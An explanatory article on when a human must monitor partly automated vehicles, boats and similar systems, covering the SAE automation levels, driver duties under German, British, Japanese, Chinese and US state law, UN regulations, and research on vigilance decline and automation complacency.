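# When a human must watch a semi-autonomous system, and when watching may become optional

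## What the duty to monitor consists of, and how it changes with the level of automation

A person with a monitoring duty must watch a partly automated machine and its surroundings, and step in when needed. Drivers have this duty in cars that steer themselves, as do many operators of drones and uncrewed ships. People who give tasks to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work on a computer, have a similar duty. The duty varies with how much of the work the machine can do and who must act when it no longer can. The most detailed vocabulary for describing these differences is the one used for cars. Much of it comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5.

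On one motorway trip, a driver might use three automated features that require different levels of attention. On the open road, the first holds the lane and keeps a gap to the car in front. The driver must still watch the road the whole time because the feature does not recognise every hazard. When traffic thickens, a traffic-jam feature takes over all of the driving. The person in the driver's seat may now stop watching, but must stay awake and within reach of the controls, since the car may signal for a human to take over when the jam clears. Further on, a third feature can drive and can also bring the car to a safe stop unaided. As far as the design goes, the person may now sleep before driving again at the exit.

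SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, April 2021) calls the person using the system a driver, a "fallback-ready user" (fallback user for short) or a passenger, depending on the level of automation. A person holds only one of these roles at a time but may hold all three in a single trip. The levels apply to features rather than vehicles because whether a car needs watching depends on which feature is on.

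### What there is to watch

The most obvious thing to monitor is the surroundings, such as traffic, pedestrians, lane markings, weather and debris. SAE International's definition of this monitoring includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response. The definition does not require constant watching. Drivers of ordinary cars glance away to read a sign or tune the radio and still drive competently.

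The system's behaviour also needs watching. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead, may fail to hold that gap in a curve. To notice this and brake, the driver must be watching the feature as well as the road. SAE uses "supervise" to mean watching the feature, correcting it, and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone.

The third thing to monitor, which is easy to overlook, is the person's own fitness to step in. SAE lists four kinds of monitoring (of the user, the driving environment, the vehicle's performance and the automation's performance), but "monitoring the user" there means checking whether the person is performing their role, not the person checking themselves. The requirement to be fit is in the definition of the fallback user, who must be "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle". The words "properly qualified" were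 new in 2021. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) required only ability. Fitness deserves separate treatment because the person must still monitor it when they can ignore the road and the feature, as in the traffic jam, where they still had to pay attention to their own drowsiness.

SAE uses the term "receptivity" for being ready to respond without watching. For example, a person can hear a fire alarm without having monitored it. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the fallback user should feel it and take over, whether or not the system gives a signal. But the user isn't expected to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror. A driver using adaptive cruise control has to do more and must act without waiting for an alert.

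### The driving task and its limits

SAE calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task. It has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling the vehicle's intentions with lights, horn or gestures. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time. Because monitoring is part of the task, a system that performs the entire task must also monitor the surroundings.

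Every feature below level 5 has a limited operating domain ("operational design domain" in the standard), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits of a domain can be flexible. A feature that needs visible lane lines may use a digital map or the car ahead to get through a short stretch where the lines have faded, and call on the human only when they stay hidden for longer.

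Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its operating domain. A human can take over the driving, or the system can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the 2021 edition defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash. The vehicle might park on the hard shoulder or, less desirably, stop in its lane. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and the upper levels make little sense otherwise. A system may drive well for hours inside its domain and still have no dependable way to end the trip when a sensor breaks.

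### The six levels

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the surroundings | Who provides the fallback | Where this holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Everywhere |
| 1, driver assistance | Human and system: the system does one of the two | Human | Human | Operating domain |
| 2, partial automation | System, under the human's supervision | Human | Human | Operating domain |
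| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, when the system asks or the vehicle evidently fails | Operating domain |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Operating domain |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

*Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the human's role at levels 0 to 2 as "You drive, you monitor." At level 3 the human must be available to take over on request, and at levels 4 and 5, "you ride."

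The monitoring duty therefore ends in two steps. Level 3 removes the duty to watch but keeps the duty to stay ready to take over. Level 4 also removes the duty to stay ready, but only inside the operating domain, and level 5 removes both duties wherever people can drive. The step from level 1 to level 2 removes neither, though drivers may feel it most because the car now steers and controls its speed at the same time. SAE International tells the public in its chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), that people using such features are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals".

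*Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis's slides on a joint project of six carmakers, compares what happens at different levels of automation when a traffic-jam feature meets an obstacle outside its operating domain, such as a load fallen from a truck. At level 2 the feature need not recognise the obstacle, so the driver has to see it. At level 3 the system has to detect that it is reaching its limits and warn a person who was not looking, early enough for that person to resume driving. At level 4 it has to find a safe place to stop, and refuse to hand over control if doing so would be dangerous. In the carmakers' terms, the human's task changes from detecting objects and events at level 2 to detecting alerts from the automation at level 3. The carmakers defined this level 3 role before they had a settled way to make it work, and Tellis acknowledges that bringing back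 a driver who has stopped watching "requires invention".

A level 4 feature must be able to stop safely without human help wherever it is designed to operate. Some level 3 features can pull onto the hard shoulder by themselves when there is one. In an interview with SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), one of the standard's drafters gave the example of a failure on a bridge without shoulders. A feature that can stop safely in most places, but not there, still needs a fallback user and remains at level 3. A car also doesn't qualify as level 4 just because it halts in its lane when the fallback user ignores a takeover request, the system's signal that the human must resume driving. SAE International classes that halt as a "failure mitigation strategy", an emergency function of the vehicle outside the automated driving system.

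A level 4 motorway feature may also alert the person in the driver's seat as the exit approaches. The person may take over to finish the trip but has no duty to do so, and if they sleep through the alert, the system stops the car safely. The levels also differ in when the system must hand over control. A level 3 system must do so as soon as the user asks, partly because the user may have felt a mechanical fault that the system does not monitor. A level 4 system may delay the handover until the car is out of a tight bend.

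Even a Level 5 system may have to pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road, as a sensible driver would, but nobody in the car has to watch for these conditions.

### What a level leaves open

A feature's automation level describes what its manufacturer intended it to do. SAE International states that no test or set of tests can conclusively verify a level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on knowledge of the design. The same intention determines the human's role, even when the human fails to perform it. A driver who neglects the road with cruise control on is still the driver, and a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback user.

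This makes the level a poor guide to safety. SAE warns against calling a feature "unsafe" because it is below level 4, and it does not treat a higher level as better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, because little can get in their way. A level 3 feature for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

The level alone also doesn't determine whether somebody must watch the system now. When a company tests a level 4 feature on public roads under a test driver's supervision, the feature is still level 4 because that is what the company is building, but the test driver must monitor it. Each country's own rules set the driver's legal duties, since J3016 is not a law and imposes no requirements.

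SAE insists that there are no intermediate levels. The drafter of the levels told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus". A maker cannot describe a car as doing all the driving "except sometimes it screws up", because a person who must watch for those mistakes is supervising, and a system that needs supervision is level 2 or below.

### How the dividing line changed

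SAE largely adopted its levels from a scheme that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published in 2013, in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE added full automation as a sixth level. The first edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), concentrated on the three highest levels. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of that edition, explicitly separates levels 2 and 3 by who monitors the driving environment. The human driver does so at level 2 and below, and the automated driving system does so at level 3 and above.

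Later editions kept the line between levels 2 and 3 but described it differently. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) characterises levels 3 to 5 by the system's performance of the complete dynamic driving task. By 2018 the headings in the main table matched this description, separating levels at which the driver "performs part or all" of the task from those at which the system performs all of it. The 2021 edition kept these headings. A likely reason for the change is that monitoring divides the levels less cleanly than it seems to, since a level 2 feature also detects lane markings and other cars to a limited extent, even though the driver must still do all the monitoring the task requires.

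*SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE International, 2021) lists the clarified distinction between levels 3 and 4 first among the 2021 changes. The 2018 text had used "request to intervene" for alerts at both levels, which blurred the difference between a level 3 user, who must respond, and a level 4 user, who may choose whether to. The 2021 revision reserves the term for level 3. It also drops a note that "monitoring includes receptivity", which was hard to reconcile with the standard's statement that receptivity is not a form of monitoring.

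A newer edition, SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), is dated 20 September 2026 in the catalogue. The catalogue description keeps levels 0 to 5 but gives them plainer names. Level 1 is now driver support for steering or speed, and level 5 is automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive.

### Supervision on a scale of its own

J3016 ties the human's role to the design of the feature. In the Alliance for Coastal Technologies' *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, Val Schmidt of the University of New Hampshire proposed a looser arrangement for uncrewed boats, with one scale for what a vessel can do and another for how closely people watch it. The autonomy scale has five levels, ranging from remote piloting by hand, through following a set route and reacting to known hazards, to sensing unknown hazards and planning.

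The supervision scale has three modes. In attended operation, watchkeepers supervise the vessel continuously over a constant data link, ready to act. In monitored operation, the operator does other work, checks the vessel at regular intervals and relies partly on alarms. In independent operation, the operator reviews the vessel's status now and then and relies largely on alarms, and the vessel may be too far away for anyone to reach it in time. Monitored operation resembles SAE level 3, except that the operator must keep checking, whereas a level 3 fallback user need not look at the road until something calls for it. None of the SAE levels includes a role with such periodic watching.

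Under this scheme, the operator chooses the level of supervision for each mission by weighing the vessel's abilities and the waters against the risk the organisation will accept. ACT gives the example of a 20-foot survey boat working ten nautical miles offshore in clear weather and light traffic. If the boat cannot warn of its own faults, its operators would probably attend it throughout. If it can report a low battery or a failing system, monitored operation becomes possible, but the risk is higher because the boat still could not report that it had snagged on fishing gear.

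A more capable boat, able to check its own behaviour and avoid obstacles, might run independently off Alaska, but ACT would hesitate to allow the same boat full independence in New York Harbor, even if it obeyed the collision regulations. A boat with basic autonomy may suit a busy harbour if people watch it closely enough. These examples are illustrative and not based on accident figures, but they show how the amount of watching can change while the machine stays the same, as it does for the test driver in a level 4 car. It can also change during a mission. If the obstacle-avoidance system breaks down, the operators may treat the vessel as less autonomous, watch it more closely and carry on.

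## Finding out whether the law requires the human to watch

The operators of a survey boat can largely decide for themselves how closely to watch it. On public roads the law decides, and the automation level alone does not settle the matter. A person in the driver's seat can work out whether they must watch by asking four questions in this order:

1. Does the law class the feature as an automated driving system, or only as driver assistance?
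2. Is the feature on, and is the car on a road and in conditions for which the feature has approval?
3. Does the traffic law of this country release the person from watching?
4. Which duties remain after that, such as staying awake, sober, licensed and within reach of the controls?

The person must watch if the feature only assists the driver, if the car has left the approved conditions, or if national traffic law does not exempt them from watching. The order of these checks matters because any such exemption usually covers only approved features used as approved.

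A feature's brand name is a poor guide to its legal class. In Germany, the system description that comes with the car is a better guide, because it must include the manufacturer's binding declaration that the feature meets the legal requirements for automated driving, according to the federal government's review of its own rules, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021). Britain will have a public register. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must identify the feature and specify how to switch it on and off and the "locations and circumstances" in which it can drive itself. British rules against marketing driver assistance as self-driving take effect on 7 January 2027, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons's *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

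### Treaty, vehicle approval and traffic law

The highest layer of law is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that obliges its member countries to adopt common traffic rules. Germany and the United Kingdom are parties to it, but Japan, China and the United States are not. The Convention requires that every moving vehicle have a driver and that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". By 2013 the second requirement had raised doubts about driver assistance, as GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records in its entry on a proposal from the carmakers' association OICA. Automated driving was even harder to reconcile with that requirement, because the person in the driver's seat might be reading.

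Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle meets the requirement to have a driver while it is using an automated driving system that complies with rules on how vehicles are built and rules on how people may operate them. Overheid.nl (2022), the Dutch government's legal database, has the definitions that came with the article. An automated driving system is one that exercises "dynamic control" on a sustained basis, and dynamic control includes "monitoring the road". A system that leaves the monitoring to a human therefore cannot qualify.

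The eight governments that proposed the article explained its limits in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). The article applies only while the vehicle is using the system, and it does not cover driver assistance. It has effect only in countries that have both sets of rules, so no country has to accept automated driving because a neighbour does. A driver who crosses a border may therefore lose permission to look away, even if the car, its software and the motorway stay the same.

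The article also doesn't specify what a person in the driver's seat may do. It removes an obstacle in the treaty and leaves the rest to each country's law on operation. A country could accept automated driving under Article 34bis and still require the person in the seat to watch.

Manufacturers must follow rules on how vehicles are built. In much of the world, an authority checks each vehicle model against technical regulations before anyone may sell it, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead. These checks establish what the vehicle can do, but drivers must follow traffic law, which determines what they may do while the system is operating.

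The introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), the approval rule for level 2 systems, describes drivers as permanently responsible for monitoring, but states that the Regulation "is not intended to establish requirements applicable to drivers". The rule assumes that drivers have a duty to watch, which comes from national traffic law.

A traffic law that lets drivers look away is of little use without an approved car. Germany's parliament passed such a law in 2017, but for four years drivers had no car in which they could use it. The first UN approval rule for a level 3 feature, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, took effect only on 22 January 2021. That April, the federal government reported that Germany had not registered any cars with such a feature and that, as far as it knew, no manufacturer had applied for approval. Where a country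 has approved cars but no such traffic law, the manufacturer may sell a feature that can drive unwatched, but the driver must still watch it.

### What UN Regulation No. 185 will change

The newest approval rule is UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems in general. It covers level 3 and above but not driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's technology blog. Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways, whereas No. 185 is open to any kind of feature for which the manufacturer can make a sufficient safety case. The vehicle categories listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) include cars, buses, lorries, vans and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle.

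The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the text in Geneva in the last week of June 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's members, giving them six months to object. Regulation No. 185 will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, on 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported at the time of the approval that the new rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which was wrong for No. 185.

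As of early December 2026, the Regulation is still legally a draft, and no manufacturer can obtain an approval under it. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the Regulation yet, will not be bound by it even if the other countries go ahead. Officials are already preparing for its use, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a first workshop on implementing it, held on 15 October.

The June session also approved a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a different treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Under this text, manufacturers would likewise have to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It has much less legal force than a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it and has them recognise one another's approvals. A global technical regulation is a template,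 as Inside Global Tech points out, and each country decides whether to turn it into domestic law. The US Department of Transportation sought public comment on the draft in January 2026, but as of May the United States still had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems.

Neither text permits a driver to look away. If No. 185 takes effect in January, more kinds of level 3 car may reach the market, and more drivers will have reason to check what their own traffic law allows.

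### Germany

Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls while an automated feature is driving. The driver must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, roughly "ready to perceive". They must take back control without delay if the system requests it, or if they notice, or obvious circumstances should have made them notice, that the conditions for using the feature no longer hold. The German federal government explains "without delay" as without culpable hesitation, which a court has to judge case by case.

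Under Section 1a(4), which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces in *§§ 1–6g Verkehrsvorschriften*, anyone who activates such a feature and uses it to control the vehicle remains the driver throughout, even with their hands off the wheel. The rules on licences and alcohol therefore still apply. The driver may not sleep either, since a sleeping person is not ready to perceive anything.

The permission holds only while the driver uses the feature as intended. A feature meant for the motorway may not be used on a country road, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The Act also requires the feature to recognise when a human must drive and to give the driver enough notice to take over. Driver assistance does not meet these conditions, and the German government warns that a driver who turns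 away while using it may be found negligent.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste read the Act's phrase "highly or fully automated" driving as covering level 3 only, although it sounds like level 4 or 5. They trace the confusion to an older German scale that the drafters used in 2017. Level 4 has its own sections, 1d to 1l, which allow it only in operating areas that the authorities have approved, with a remote supervisor in place of a driver. On 26 March 2026 the Bundestag passed a bill to replace the phrase with just "automated", and the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) records the upper house's consent on 8 May.

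The law is less clear about phones. Section 23(1a) of the separate Road Traffic Regulations, as given in Haufe's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung § 23 Sonstige Pflichten von Fahrzeugführenden*, forbids anyone driving a vehicle to pick up or hold an electronic device. Even a mounted device may be used only by voice or with a brief glance. The limit on glances can hardly apply when a statute lets the driver look away altogether. The ban on holding a device may well still apply, because a driver can look away from the road without holding anything. On a cautious reading, the driver may use the car's own screen but should not use a phone.

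### Great Britain

To pass the British test for self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel "autonomously" both safely and legally. Under section 1(5) of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention", so a feature that is safe only because somebody is watching does not pass the test.

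The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person who may stop watching the "user-in-charge". This is someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature is on. Section 47 protects that person from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, so they commit no offence if it speeds or runs a red light.

For all other purposes the user-in-charge counts as the driver. The protection does not cover "the condition or qualifications of the driver", so being drunk or unlicensed remains an offence. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the person has chosen to leave. The person must also not set off in a car whose dangerous state would have been obvious to a careful user. These responsibilities last until somebody else takes charge or the feature is off, even if the person climbs into the back.

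The British and German rules differ on what the person has to notice. A German driver must respond to obvious circumstances even if the system gives no signal. The British protection ends once the system has issued a takeover request and the time for responding has run out, and the Act contains no similar exception for warning signs the person should have noticed. If a tyre bursts and the system gives no signal, the German driver has to react, while a British user-in-charge who carries on reading keeps the protection. The SAE standard would require a fallback user to take over in the same situation.

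None of this helps a British driver yet. According to the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, section 46, which defines the user-in-charge, was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024. The part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, the government aims to implement the Act in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), puts full implementation, including the authorisation of vehicles, in the second half of that year.

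Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect with Parliament's approval, and the consultation on those principles closed only on 9 September 2026. Until the scheme starts, anyone using a level 3 feature on a British road has the same duty to watch as any other driver.

Some details are also unsettled. The Act lets ministers change or clarify how older traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge, and the government has called for evidence on this person's responsibility for offences, as the law firm Slaughter and May describes in *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. For example, the protection in section 47 probably does not cover holding a phone, because that is something the person does and has little to do with how the vehicle is driven.

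### Japan and China

Japan has allowed level 3 cars on public roads since April 2020, when amendments to its vehicle and traffic laws took effect. Drivers in Japan may not normally hold a phone to make a call or gaze at a screen, but Article 71-4-2 of the amended Road Traffic Act lifts that ban while an approved automated system is driving, on three conditions. The vehicle must be in proper order, the system must be within its conditions of use, and the driver must be able to notice at once if either condition stops being met and to operate the car reliably.

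This is closer to the German rule than to the British one, since the driver has to notice more than a takeover request. It is clearer about phones than either rule. The Act also counts using the automated system as driving, so the person still needs a licence and must be sober.

China has moved more cautiously. In December 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology granted the country's first level 3 permits to two models, for use by named fleet operators on specified roads. One could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. In June 2026, the ministry said it was speeding up work on mandatory national standards, with more detailed requirements for levels 3 and 4 than the global regulation and stronger rules on training users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*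 (2026).

Those standards will bind manufacturers. For drivers, China's national traffic law had no general exemption from watching at the end of 2025, and its implementing regulations forbid hand-held calls and other acts that interfere with safe driving. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations on intelligent vehicles require the driver of a level 3 car to stay in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and its surroundings, and be ready to take over at any time. The engineering standard would let the same driver look away, so anyone who relied on the level alone would wrongly conclude that watching is optional in Shenzhen.

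### California and Florida

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, so whether a human must watch can depend on the state. Florida has one of the broadest exemptions from watching. Section 316.85 of its statutes treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while the system is engaged, whether or not a person is inside, and the state's texting ban exempts anyone using such a system. The definition includes systems limited to a particular operating domain, so it covers level 3. A car that still needs a human must be able to alert a licensed person on board when the system fails.

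In California, by contrast, the person in the driver's seat is the operator of an autonomous vehicle under section 38750 of the Vehicle Code. The hand-held phone law, section 23123.5, forbids driving while holding and using a phone, and as of 2025 it had no exception for automated driving. A lawyer could argue that someone whose car is driving itself is not "driving" under that section, but relying on that argument would be risky.

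California also shows why the approved conditions need to be checked separately. The state's 2023 permit for Mercedes-Benz's level 3 feature allowed it only on certain highways, in daylight, and at up to 40 miles per hour. Above that speed, the permit did not cover the feature, so the driver could not rely on it to look away from the road.

### Reading email at 110 km/h

Suppose a car has a level 2 feature and a level 3 feature, and the level 3 feature is approved under UN rules for motorways at up to 130 km/h. The driver is reading email while the car travels at 110 km/h. Such cars are rare. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, Mercedes-Benz and BMW both won German approval for level 3 features but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and low demand.

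A driver who reads an email on a German motorway with the level 2 feature on is breaking the law, because reading it takes more than the brief glance that the device rule allows. If there is a crash, the driver's inattention may also count as negligence. With the level 3 feature on, the driver may read, preferably on the car's built-in screen, but must stay awake. The driver must also take over promptly when prompted, or when it is obvious that the feature should no longer be driving, such as in sudden heavy snow that it was not designed for.

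On a British motorway in December 2026, the driver must watch the road whichever feature is on. The car has no British authorisation, because nobody can grant one yet, and its German approval doesn't change the driver's duty. Reading email may count as careless driving, and holding a phone to read it is an offence in itself. Once Britain has authorised the level 3 feature, the driver will be able to stop watching, but whether they may hold the phone will depend on rules the government hasn't settled yet.

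In Japan, a driver using the level 2 feature is still banned from gazing at a screen. The level 3 feature lifts that ban, even for a handheld phone, as long as the driver could notice a problem at once and take over. Most Japanese expressways have a limit of 100 km/h or less, so the example's speed of 110 km/h is legal only on the few stretches where 120 is allowed. The feature must also be approved for that speed. Honda's traffic-jam feature, the first level 3 system that Japan approved, could not drive at 110 km/h, so its driver would have had to put the phone away.

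## What monitoring demands of a person, and why attention fades

A driver using a level 2 feature on the motorway has little physical work to do but a good deal of mental work. The driver has to scan the road, predict what other road users will do and how the car will respond, notice when the car responds differently, and decide whether to step in.

Ordinary driving involves most of these steps. When a lorry ahead signals to change lanes, a competent driver sees it, expects it to move across, and slows down. A supervising driver must also judge whether the system has detected the lorry. Driver assistance does not have to give a warning, so the driver usually has to infer this from whether the car slows.

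This extra judgement takes time. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) approaches a stationary queue. Firm braking would stop it in about 75 metres, and its driver assistance normally starts braking 150 metres away. A driver who waits to see whether the system will brake has 75 metres left, or 2.5 seconds, to notice that it hasn't, decide to intervene and press the pedal. A driver without assistance could have started slowing on first seeing the queue, but a supervisor who did so every time would be driving the car instead of supervising the system.

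In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, writes that people take a fraction of a second to respond at best, and tens of seconds when a situation needs thought. Predicting the car's behaviour also requires knowledge that ordinary driving does not. For example, few owners would think that a feature might recognise traffic lights stacked vertically but not those mounted side by side. Koopman says a car that stops at most red lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows that stopping is their job.

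### The clock test

Research on how long people can keep watching began with a wartime problem. British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more of the blips on their screens the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that Mackworth devised and published in 1948. People watched a 6-inch pointer move round a blank white surface, one step a second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

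In Mackworth's two-hour test, detection accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments reproduced it, and at least half of the total loss typically occurred in the first 15 minutes. In Mackworth's test, a half-hour break restored performance completely.

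Mackworth also tried to motivate people. After an hour, some received a telephone message encouraging them to try harder, and their detection improved sharply. Others learned in advance that signals would be more likely while an aircraft on a second display was crossing a danger zone, but this made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the telephone call as an interruption and conclude that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The call both interrupted and encouraged people, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

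We cannot work out from these figures how many minutes a driver can watch a car. People detect signals better when they are stronger or last longer, and a stopped lorry is large and stays in view, while a skipped step is brief and faint. But Mackworth's signals came 36 times an hour, and a good driver assistance system may need help far less often. People miss more signals when signals are rare or could appear anywhere.

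More complex displays have produced conflicting results. When one researcher had people watch three displays at once, detection declined from the first signal. In other experiments, with 6 to 36 sources to watch, detection hardly declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, give a long, straight, nearly empty highway as an example of a vigilance task. They class city driving at rush hour as a different, more intense kind of attention, so the clock test probably represents highway driving better than city driving.

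### Why watching is tiring

A person who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from the background, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from the background, as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals the person reports, F is the share of non-signals they mistakenly report as signals, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

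Suppose someone first reports 84% of signals and 2% of non-signals, and an hour later reports 69% and 0.5%. These made-up figures give a d′ of just over 3 both times, so the person can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting.

Klein and Feltmate add another possibility, that the person has looked away or is thinking about something else. Such lapses reduce both correct reports and false alarms, so researchers can easily mistake them for caution. Hemmerich and colleagues review recent studies, the later of which found that caution and lapses reliably accounted for the decline, but loss of sensitivity did not. In a car, a cautious supervisor waits for stronger evidence that the system has gone wrong, while one whose attention has lapsed does not see the problem.

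Watching is demanding and stressful, even when little happens. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that people rate the mental workload of vigilance tasks as high. People also become less engaged and more distressed during these tasks, and the changes are larger when the task is harder.

Measurements of blood flow in the brain provide some evidence that doesn't rely on people's own ratings. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes an experiment in which people judged the lengths of lines for 30 minutes while researchers used ultrasound to measure the speed of blood flow to each half of the brain. Detection and blood flow declined together. Blood flow stayed steady in people who looked at the same display for 30 minutes with nothing to detect, so sitting still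 in front of a dull screen does not explain the drop in blood flow.

Some researchers infer that watching uses up mental resources faster than the brain can replenish them. Grier et al. (2003) also consider workload findings consistent with declining resources rather than declining arousal. Blood flow in the brain falls along with performance, but this does not prove that a shortage of resources causes people to miss signals. Helton and Russell (2015) describe a rival account in which people miss signals because the task is monotonous and not demanding enough. Hemmerich and colleagues find that no single theory yet explains all the results.

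Whether attention fades because of overload or boredom matters for design, because giving a driver an extra task should make detection worse if the cause is overload but might improve it if the cause is boredom. Both explanations fit the finding that breaks restore performance.

### Complacency

The vigilance decrement appears even when people have no machine to rely on. Automation gives them another reason to miss things, because they come to expect the machine to handle problems. Researchers call this automation complacency. Koopman gives the hypothetical example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row. It is hard to believe that any driver would still have a foot ready over the brake at the thousandth.

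*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how such complacency affects performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the system for faults. For some people the automation caught a constant share of the faults, and for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected its failures much less well than those whose automation varied.

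*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of this design with 24 adults. The automation monitored four gauges, on which 16 faults occurred every ten minutes. It detected 14 of them when its reliability was high and 9 when it was low. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key. People whose automation alternated between high and low reliability soon detected more than 80% of these missed faults, while the others stayed well below that.

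The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability then improved but never caught up. Whether that reliability was high or low made no significant difference. Predictability seems to have caused the complacency in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that more reliable automation makes people watch less.

The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers warned participants that the automation was imperfect but told them to concentrate on the target and the fuel. In the 1993 work, people whose only task was to watch for faults did it very well, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that complacency depends partly on where people direct their attention when several things compete for it. A phone or a conversation can compete for a supervising driver's attention in the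 same way.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that better automation can make the human's job harder. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever could not be automated. The remaining work is often to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

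Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. The operator also needs time to learn what the plant is currently doing, and some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. In an emergency the operator doesn't have that long, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

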